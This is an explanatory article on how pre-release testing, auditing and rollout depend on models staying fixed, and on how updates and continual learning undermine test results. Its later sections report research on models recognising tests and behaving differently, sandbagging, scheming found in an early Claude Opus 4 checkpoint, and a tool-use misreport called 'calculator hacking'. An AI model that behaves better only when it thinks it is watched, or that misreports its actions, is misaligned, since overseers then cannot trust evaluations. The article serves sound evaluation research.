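# Fixed and changing AI models: how testing, versioning, auditing, red-teaming and staged rollout depend on a stable system

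## Fixed models and the ways a deployed system changes

A fixed AI model, sometimes called static or frozen, is one whose weights stay the same between testing and use. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to an input. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants are fixed in this sense, and the usual ways of checking them rely on it. Developers test a model before release, auditors from outside the product team examine it and document a finding, and red-teamers search for inputs or situations that make it fail or cause harm. They all examine the system at one moment, and other people then apply the results to months of later use. That is sound only if the system still behaves as it did when it was examined. Version names and staged rollouts, in which a small share of users gets a release first, depend on the same assumption.

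People use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, tools such as web search, stored memories, filters that block some inputs or outputs, and the software that picks which model answers. Any of these other parts can change while the model's weights stay fixed.

### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple, connected units. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, describes how each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random. In training, a program gives the network a piece of text, measures how far its prediction fell from the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers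 do this first on text from across the internet (pre-training). A shorter phase, post-training, then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a company's product runs on one of them. A checkpoint offered under a dated or numbered name that is meant to stay the same is called a snapshot.

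During use, the network computes an answer from its weights without changing them, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on the weights. Transformer calls this good for now, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates.

Developers therefore usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it, and then deploy it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that the freezing step is easy to miss, although every later step depends on it. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it tests a fixed model that the developer intends to ship unchanged. The result stays valid until the next update, when the institute can test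 again. The paper also acknowledges that outsiders have little information about how often companies update the models behind a product name, so they mostly have to trust that developers follow this order.

### Four kinds of change after release

Suppose a company makes a coding assistant called Tern. Its testers check, among many other things, that Tern asks for confirmation before deleting files. It does, and the company releases it in January.

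In April the company trains Tern on newer code and issues a new checkpoint as Tern 2. The company chose this change, which may have altered all the weights. Because the change has a date and a name, the testers can repeat the deletion test before anyone uses Tern 2. Such releases are frequent. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year. Many of these are different sizes of the same model, so the count overstates how quickly one model replaces another. A single checkpoint can stay in service for a long time. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026, before November 2027. Customers can change weights too. Google's Vertex AI platform lets them adapt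 Gemini models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen base. The customer decides to make this change, and Google's own test results cover only the base.

In May, users complain that Tern interrupts them too often. A product team adds a line to Tern's standing instructions telling it to work without unnecessary questions, and connects a tool that runs commands on the user's machine. The weights are the same as in April, but the deletion test may now give a different result. The product team may not have told the testers about either change.

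Companies also deliberately offer the same model with different safeguards. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that Anthropic restricts who can buy it. Model routing goes further by sending some requests to a different set of weights within the same product. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. If Anthropic changed which requests it flags, some users would get answers from a different model even though none of the models had changed.

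In June a programmer loses patience with questions about a folder of temporary files and types "stop asking me about deletions". Tern complies for the rest of the session because the remark is in its context window, the text the model processes each time it answers. Tern also has a memory feature, which stores information outside the weights and reads it again in later sessions, and it saves the note "User does not want confirmation before deleting." A week later, Tern reads the note in a new session about a production database. The company built the memory feature, but nobody there chose this change. It came from a remark about one folder, which the note recorded as a general rule, and it affects only this user's Tern.

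Now suppose the company lets Tern learn from its own use. Every night, a procedure adjusts the weights according to the suggestions that programmers accepted that day. Programmers in a hurry accept more suggestions when Tern acts without asking for confirmation, so over some weeks the confirmation prompts become less frequent for every user. The company chose the procedure and its users supplied the data, but nobody chose the outcome or examined the weights from any particular night. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a similar imaginary assistant, CodeBot, which gradually refuses less often because users who push back usually turn out to have honest reasons. Both thought experiments describe a mechanism but give no evidence of how fast it would work or whether a competent developer would fail to notice.

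Stored notes are also easier to repair than changed weights. The programmer can find Tern's note and delete it. As the Initiative observes, nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad habit from a model's weights. Tern's maker could return to an earlier checkpoint, but the assistant would lose everything useful it had learned since.

### Three levels of continual learning

The changes from June onward are commonly called continual learning, meaning change in a system's behaviour after release as a result of its own experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative limits the term to changes to the weights and expressly excludes memory, while *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, includes memory and even context. The broader definition is more useful for questions about testing, because a tester needs to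 know whether behaviour has changed, whatever the cause.

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning into three levels according to the part of the system that adapts:

- In-context learning builds up over the turns of one session and disappears when the session ends. Any chat of more than one message involves it.
- Storage-based learning uses an external store that the system writes to and reads from in later turns or sessions. Chatbot memory belongs here, and so do files that an agent keeps for itself and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents from a database and places them in the context.
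- Parameter-based learning changes the weights, or the architecture of an agent, in response to experience after release, and the change persists across sessions.

A system can combine the levels. Storage-based and parameter-based learning can run separately for each user or on one shared copy. With a shared copy, what the system learns from one user carries over to all the others.

The paper formalizes this. After turn *t* of session *s*, a system has an internal state *z*(*s*,*t*), which may include earlier messages, memories and the weights. The system draws its response to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*), so the same input can produce a different distribution of responses in a different state. In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, *z*(*s*,*t*) = *z*(0,0) for every *s* and *t*. The distribution then depends only on the input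 and is the same over time and across users. Both properties are necessary for one tester's result in January to hold for a different user in June.

"Frozen" is much stricter here than "fixed". A chatbot with fixed weights stops being frozen at the second message of a conversation, because the first is still in its context. Hardly any product on sale is frozen by this definition. In-context learning is the mildest departure, though, because it resets with each session and developers already include long conversations in their tests before release. Memory that lasts for years is further from what those tests reproduce, which is one reason the paper recommends that evaluators follow a system's behavioural trajectory, meaning how its capabilities and tendencies change as experience accumulates.

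The three levels exclude new versions from the developer and fine-tuning at a user's request because these are one-off, deliberate acts. Tern's April checkpoint and May instructions fall outside the levels because neither came from the system's own experience, but either could have invalidated the result of the deletion test.

### Why developers want systems that learn

A fixed model's knowledge goes out of date. If Tern's training data ends in December, it does not know about a programming library released in March. Tern also repeats a mistake that a programmer corrected last week, and it does not learn her team's conventions unless somebody writes them down for it. Stephanie Chan adds, in the February 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that a system that learns only in context loses what it learned after every session and has to spend resources learning it again.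 Updating the model itself can cost millions of dollars, according to an Inc. Russia report on Synapse, a Georgia Institute of Technology method for training new knowledge into an existing model.

Developers can partly make up for fixed weights with context and storage. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of August 2026, argues that ever longer context will hit a bottleneck on long tasks and that external memory needs some way of forgetting. Plain context is still hard to beat, though. Keeping the full context did better than several purpose-built memory systems on a benchmark called CL-Bench, according to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Writing knowledge into the weights isn't always best either. When the Georgia Tech researchers taught models about invented events of the years 2030 to 2035, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly with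 Synapse and 63.32% with one of the best rival methods. But looking the answer up in a database still worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane.

The main technical obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which "learning new tasks sacrifices proficiency on old tasks" (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*). It happens because the same weights serve many skills. If Tern is trained only on Rust for two weeks, the adjustments that improve its Rust also disturb weights that its Python depends on. Its habit of asking before deleting anything is also stored in those weights, and nothing protects it from the same changes.

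How serious the problem remains is disputed. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer calls it no less inevitable in modern language models, with some evidence that larger ones forget more. Chan considers it less of an issue now, because large models have more capacity and less interference between the things they have learned, because LoRA leaves the base weights alone, and because developers can mix old training data with the new. The two disagree about the effect of size. They are closer on the rest, since Transformer lists much the same workarounds and Chan calls them incomplete because most work for a single step and do not accumulate.

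### Products, research and predictions in late 2026

Every chatbot uses in-context learning, and storage-based learning is now a common product feature. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes three stages in the development of ChatGPT's memory. In April 2024, ChatGPT began saving short notes, mostly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it named dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. The June 2026 version rebuilds that process and revises memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Users can read a summary and correct it.

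The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that, on OpenAI's own tests, the success rate for recalling facts about a user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. As memory improves, ChatGPT's behavior in a two-year-old account can differ more from its behavior in the blank account a tester is likely to open. Anthropic's feature, also called "dreaming", lets its Claude Managed Agents review their history after a session, according to *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding 'Dreaming' to Their LLMs*, a second-hand account by PaperAgent.

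Google uses the word "dreaming" for a process that does change the weights. It is part of the "sleep framework" that Google Research presented on 27 October 2026, based on *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026). In the waking phase, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. It then stops taking input and enters a consolidation stage, in which it opens up dormant groups of weights and moves the new material into them, so that new facts do not overwrite old ones. In the dreaming stage, it generates practice examples that mix its areas of knowledge, filters them, and trains on those that pass.

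When the researchers had a model learn one unfamiliar language after another, it kept the earlier ones almost intact, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning did not. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* lists the limits: the experiments used small open models from the Qwen family, the new facts came from documents rather than users' conversations, nobody outside the team has replicated the results, and Google gave no plan for deployment.

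In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint that appeared on 16 November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of its own graded answers to maths problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) summarises the results. In eight reported sessions under the main protocol, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another as they would have to in continual learning. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its authors want a person to approve every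 self-modified model.

By late November 2026, none of the large laboratories appears to have announced a general-purpose product whose weights update continuously as people use it, although Cursor, which makes a code editor, comes closer by releasing new checkpoints at short intervals. Earlier forecasts disagreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did not expect the problem to be solved within the next few years. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described continual learning at scale as "pretty far by AI timelines". Amodei and Douglas work for a company that benefits from such expectations, and "satisfying" is vague enough to fit most outcomes. Search Engine Journal proposes a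 more specific test for Google's sleep framework, which will have remained a research direction if about 18 months pass without a model announcement that mentions periodic updates between releases or anything like a consolidation cycle.

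## What a pre-release test proves, and for how long

Suppose that before Tern's release its testers give it 3,000 tasks that involve deleting files, and it asks for confirmation every time. To conclude that Tern will rarely delete a customer's files without asking, they have to assume that customers will use the same system, that customers' requests will resemble the ones in the test, and that Tern behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. Freezing the weights helps with the first assumption, but the other two can fail even if the weights never change.

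### From clean trials to a failure rate

If all three assumptions hold, 3,000 trials without a failure let the testers say with 95% confidence that Tern's failure rate is at most 0.1%, but not that Tern never fails. To derive this bound, let *p* be the probability that Tern deletes without asking on a task of the kind in the test. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers can rule out every value of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p* the left side is close to e^(−*np*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this value is about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

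The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But the test can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 unwanted deletions a day if customers give Tern a million deletion tasks daily. Rarer harms need many more trials. To bound a failure rate at one in ten million, the testers would need 30 million clean runs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge that their own work at OpenAI has this limit, and that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

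The bound also depends on how many of the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 situations and reworded each one 100 times, and Tern's behaviour depends on the situation and hardly at all on the wording, they effectively have 30 trials and a bound of nearly 10%. The bound also covers only the failures that somebody noticed, so if a grading program catches half of all failures, the limit on the true failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

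### After an update

The company now changes Tern. The old test result is still evidence about the new version if the two versions respond in nearly the same way. Total variation distance is a standard measure of how much they differ. For a single request, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' probabilities for each possible response. The table gives an invented example with three possible responses.

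| Response to one request | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete these files?" | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| "Shall I go ahead?" | 39.9% | 39.9% | 37.9% |
| Deletes without asking | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Both updates are at a distance of 2% from the old version. Update A moved all of that probability into unwanted deletions, and Update B only changed how Tern phrases its question. The distance can't tell them apart, but it does set a limit: no group of responses can gain more probability than the distance, and deleting without asking is one such group. Averaged over all requests, this gives

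new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + average total variation distance.

If the old bound is 0.1% and the average distance is 2%, the new bound is 2.1%. That is 21 times weaker, although the change affects only one response in fifty. About 140 clean trials of the new version would establish the same bound, so most of the value of the original 3,000 trials is lost.

The testers would also have to know the distance, which is hard to measure in a useful way. A developer who has both sets of weights can calculate how likely each version is to produce a given text, and can estimate the distance from a sample of responses. But a response may run to hundreds of words, and small shifts in the probability of each word accumulate. Two versions that give the same advice in slightly different wording can end up almost 100% apart, in which case the bound is correct but rules out almost nothing. For an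 agent, the responses also depend on what its tools return. The testers could ignore wording and sort responses into "asked" and "deleted without asking". The distance is then the difference between the two failure rates, but finding it requires running the deletion test on the new version, so in practice people rerun the test.

The same applies to updates that leave the weights unchanged. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. A model plays them through a harness, the software that manages its context and passes its moves to the game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% in the neutral one that the benchmark's organisers use for everybody. The 37-point difference comes from software that a company could change at any time. A capability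 score from one harness is weak evidence of what the model can do in a better one.

### Why evaluations expire

A company that ships a few versions a year can plan to rerun its tests on each one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this stops working once a system learns from its users, because they then get a series of slightly different models and the evaluators' report describes only the first. The Initiative says such an evaluation has a half-life and proposes that evaluators state a validity horizon, a date after which nobody should rely on the result.

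Its examples include abilities as well as habits. The imaginary CodeBot passes a test showing that it has little skill at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Over the next few months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns from these conversations. The test result is then no longer accurate, even though nobody attacked the system or intended the change.

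An expiry date would have to rest on a measure of how much each update changes the model's responses. If each night's learning moved Tern's responses by 0.1% on average, in the worst case the bound of 0.1% would double after the first night and reach 3.1% after thirty. Nobody has such a figure for a commercial system, and the worst case is unlikely because it requires every change to push in the harmful direction. "Half-life" is therefore a metaphor so far. It suggests steady decay at a known rate, whereas a learning system might stay the same for months and then change within a week.

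Chan had made much the same argument, with more attention to cost, in a 2025 keynote at CoLLAS, a conference on lifelong learning agents. Developers test a model extensively on fixed benchmarks and with red-teamers before publishing its model card, which Chan likens to a nutrition label. These methods are too expensive to run continually, and so is the reinforcement learning that gives a model its good behaviour. A developer who found a problem in a nightly version therefore could not repeat that training every night.

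How bad this is depends on how many models there are, how often they change and by how much. Chan imagines that every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, and asks the audience whether that is realistic. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, and putting each through Tern's 3,000 trials would take more than 2 billion runs a day. A developer would instead test a few versions and trust that the ones in between were similar, which brings back the problem of measuring the distance between versions.

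Chan names two less demanding checks that might still work after a model changes. One is a classifier that inspects inputs and outputs during use, so it doesn't depend on an earlier test result. The other is metamorphic testing, which checks whether behaviour stays the same across a change that shouldn't matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws at night as it does by day, and testers can check this in both 2025 and 2030 even if the laws change in between. For Tern, testers could compare its deletions in a Python project with those in a Rust project. Chan says that researchers had not yet applied either check to continual learning and that both are probably insufficient.

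Frequent testing also has a danger, as the Initiative and Chan both describe, because a learning system can learn from its tests. Suppose Tern's testers work through the ordinary product, and the nightly procedure trains on their sessions too. The testers reject every suggestion that deletes without asking. Tern could learn from this to ask for confirmation in general, which would be welcome. But it could instead learn to ask only in tidy sample projects with names like "demo", where testers work, while hurried customers teach it not to ask in other projects. Its test results would then improve while its behaviour in ordinary use got worse.

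The testers can prevent the direct form of this by testing a copy of tonight's Tern and then discarding it, so that nothing from the test reaches the weights. The indirect form remains, because if the company drops every version that fails and continues training from those that pass, it gradually selects for versions that pass this particular test. This already happens with fixed models, since developers consider test scores when choosing which checkpoint to release, but a system with nightly versions would repeat the selection hundreds of times a year.

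### Tests of earlier checkpoints

Even when a model doesn't learn after release, evaluators sometimes test a different system from the one users get. Outside groups need weeks to test a model, and the developer often keeps training it in the meantime.

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help, and found that the versions it tested were ineffective at this. OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card, the safety report published with the model, that the Center had not had access to the final version, which could take in longer texts and solved some problems better. Two years later Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, and Anthropic released a later one. Because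 the tested and released versions differed, the tests could have made GPT-4 look safer than it was, and they probably made Claude Opus 4 look less safe than it was.

Such mismatches are partly a sign that testing works, because a developer who tests early can still fix what the tests find. According to the card for the GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted what both models refuse after it saw a drop in their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Any refusal test from before the adjustment describes models that OpenAI did not ship. OpenAI was right to address the drop, but somebody has to repeat the affected tests afterwards, and outside groups may no longer have the time or the access.

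OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo. To apply such findings to the product, a reader has to know which checkpoint each group tested and what the developer changed afterwards. Closer access would help, because an assessor with several checkpoints can run the same test on each and see whether a finding persists through later training. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will receive selected training checkpoints and unreleased models over four months.

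### New users, tools and events

Suppose the company solves all of this by freezing Tern's weights, instructions and software for a year and testing exactly that system. Its customers will still change, and the arithmetic for updates also applies to changes in the mix of requests. If 5% of next month's tasks involve a cloud-storage tool that didn't exist when the testers wrote their test, the test won't have covered those tasks. If Tern fails on all of them, its overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1%.

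OpenAI has measured how much such shifts matter. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Grading programs counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and after the release the researchers ran the same count on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

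The forecasts were informative but imprecise, with most falling within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay unchanged from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

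Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by changes in what users wrote from the error caused by differences between the simulated and real environments. The environment accounted for the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly encouraging for testing next quarter's model on last quarter's conversations. The researchers caution that the result held between similar models and is not evidence about what happens when a model's capabilities or tools change suddenly.

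Another of their results suggests that a fixed model is less of an advantage than it seems. They compared how much each misbehaviour rate varied during one model's release with how much it changed when the next model replaced it. For the typical category, the variation within one release was larger. For the categories that changed most, replacing the model made the bigger difference. OpenAI was also revising its standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users can't account for all of the variation within a release. Still, a rate measured in the first week of a release would often have been further off by the last week than a rate carried over from one model to the next.

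Outside evaluators are less able to keep up with such changes because OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations with them. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The difference is smaller than one might expect, given how much chatbot use has changed since 2023. However, the comparison covers only chat, and there is no equivalent public dataset for agents that work with a company's own files and tools.

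### Models that recognise tests

The assumption that a model behaves the same in tests as in use has become the most doubtful of the three. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1. Williams and colleagues later asked GPT-5.2 a similar question about its own transcripts. It classified as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests and 5.38% of the transcripts from real use. Much of the evidence was plain formatting, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

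A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. The researchers checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 writes before answering. It mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on a group of tests for scheming and 1.2% of runs on a group of tests for cheating on tasks. In real use the figure was 0.018%. These counts miss any recognition that a model doesn't write down. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on it.

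OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that after the company trained its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming, the rate at which the model withheld or distorted relevant information in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that some of the fall might have come from the model recognising that it was being tested and behaving better as a result.

More recently, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning described the situation as a test in 57.0%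 to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs in which they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. This makes some sense, because an agent that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. To check whether the guesses themselves affected the results, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose or a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real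 cases, and all six models came from one company.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, acknowledges that when models recognise a test, misbehaviour in real use can look rarer or more common than it is. It also reports that models that did better on the warnings test tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still rank models, but its failure rates did not carry over to real use, and a bound such as 3/*n* depends on their doing so.

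More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, it classified 5.12% of the results as tests, about the same as for genuine traffic. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because their tools have to respond plausibly. The researchers used a second model to imitate the tools and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and records of earlier tool responses. A model asked to pick the real transcript from each pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI expects such gains to be temporary, because an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The GPT-6.2 card already reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. If a company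 runs the same test on two successive versions and the score changes, the cause may be a change in how often the model recognizes that it is being tested.

### What fixed weights secure

Fixed weights help ensure that users get the system the testers examined, but the testers must also have had the final checkpoint, and the company must keep the instructions, tools, filters and serving software the same. Even with fixed weights, users' requests may differ from those used in testing, and the model may behave differently in a test than in real work. For either reason, Tern could have perfect test results in January and do badly in June with the same weights.

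Keeping a model fixed does make those problems easier to study, because observations of an unchanged system can be combined. Suppose the company monitors Tern after release and finds no unwanted deletion in 300,000 real tasks. If its monitor is reliable, the bound falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. These tasks come from actual customers, so the new bound relies much less on the test resembling real use or on Tern behaving the same way in both. The company can also compare Tern's failure rate in tests with its rate in use and correct later results from the same test for the difference. If Tern changes every night, the 300,000 tasks are spread over many versions, and the company can combine them only by assuming that those versions behave alike.

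## How weight updates can undo earlier test results

Average scores are poor evidence that two versions of Tern behave alike. Suppose Tern solves 90% of a set of programming tasks and Tern 2 solves 92%. Tern 2 might solve everything Tern solved plus another 2% of the tasks, or it might solve 5% that Tern failed and fail 3% that Tern solved. The scores give only the net change, so Tern could have solved all, some or none of the 8% of tasks that Tern 2 fails.

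### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The term comes from image classification, where Yan and colleagues defined the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) as the share of all items that are negative flips. For Tern 2 that is 3%. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie and colleagues found negative flips in text classification and explained why the usual software methods don't catch them. A programmer who changes one module of an ordinary program can concentrate on testing the parts that use it, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with separate functions, so an update gives little indication of which behaviours to retest. *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes negative flips from catastrophic forgetting. A negative flip concerns the same task before and after an update, and the new version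 may be better at that task overall.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five real updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both versions answered the same questions with randomness switched off. Sheng and Lu divided the number of flips by the number of items the old version got right, a method that would give 3.3% for Tern 2. The table shows their results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MATH, a set of harder maths problems.

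| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost | MATH: change in accuracy (points) | MATH: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +7.5 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +23.6 | 20.0% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +19.6 | 6.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +32.0 | 17.7% |

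Llama 3.1 did far better than Llama 3 at maths but still failed a fifth of the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. The MMLU-Pro figures probably overstate the loss of ability. The models had to answer without working anything out, and Qwen2.5 got only 1,245 of 3,000 questions right. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and the next version guesses differently. Consistent with this, the flips on MMLU-Pro were concentrated among answers in which the old model had little confidence. That pattern was weaker for maths and weaker still for code. On GSM8K, a set of simpler maths problems that Qwen2.5 had nearly mastered, Qwen3 failed 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had got right, or 2.6%. This is close to Tern's invented figures and is the lowest rate in any of the 30 combinations of update and benchmark.

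A company that could predict the flips could send those requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three cases. In the best case, a coding test, this repaired 5 of the 17 flips (29.4%) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the old version got some requests wrong that the new version got right. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

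Developers can also train models to produce fewer flips. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) looked at companies that train a small adapter for their own task on top of someone else's base model. When the base model changed and the researchers retrained the adapter by the same procedure, negative flips appeared. They therefore trained an additional "compatibility adapter", which imitates the new version where its own next-word prediction is correct and the old version where it is wrong. This removed up to 40% of the negative flips. They also count a change from one wrong answer to another as a problem, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

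These benchmarks measure skill, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Tern's deletion test is easy to judge from its score because the old version passed all 3,000 tasks, so every failure by the new version is a negative flip and lowers the total. A model that refuses 97% of harmful requests both before and after an update is harder to judge, because it may now answer some requests that are much more dangerous than the ones it used to answer.

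### Identical outputs and different updates

Rerunning a test on the new version reveals changed results only for the items in that test. It would be less work to know beforehand whether a model will keep its good behaviour through an update. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that nobody can establish this from the model's outputs alone.

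Their proof needs a definition of good behaviour before and after an update. Let *O* be a set of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), each made up of an input and an output that the model must not give to it. For Tern, *x* might be a request to tidy a folder and *y* a deletion without a question. A model *f* with weights *θ* is statically aligned if *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair in *O*. Now take a set of training examples *V* and make one training step on it:

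*θ*⁺ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*; *V*).

Here *L* is the model's error on *V*, the gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and the step size *α* sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. The model is *V*-robust if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, for every *α* ≥ 0. This condition is lenient because it covers only one step, while real fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) takes many. It is also strict, since it includes step sizes that no sensible developer would use.

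The proof uses a simple fact about networks with more than one layer. Suppose the last part of a network has two layers, with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, and computes *f*(*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Choose any invertible matrix *A*, replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁, and replace *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹. Then

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁,

because *A*⁻¹ and *A* cancel. The two networks give identical outputs for every possible input. But a training step changes each layer by an amount that depends on the weights in the other layer, and those weights are now different.

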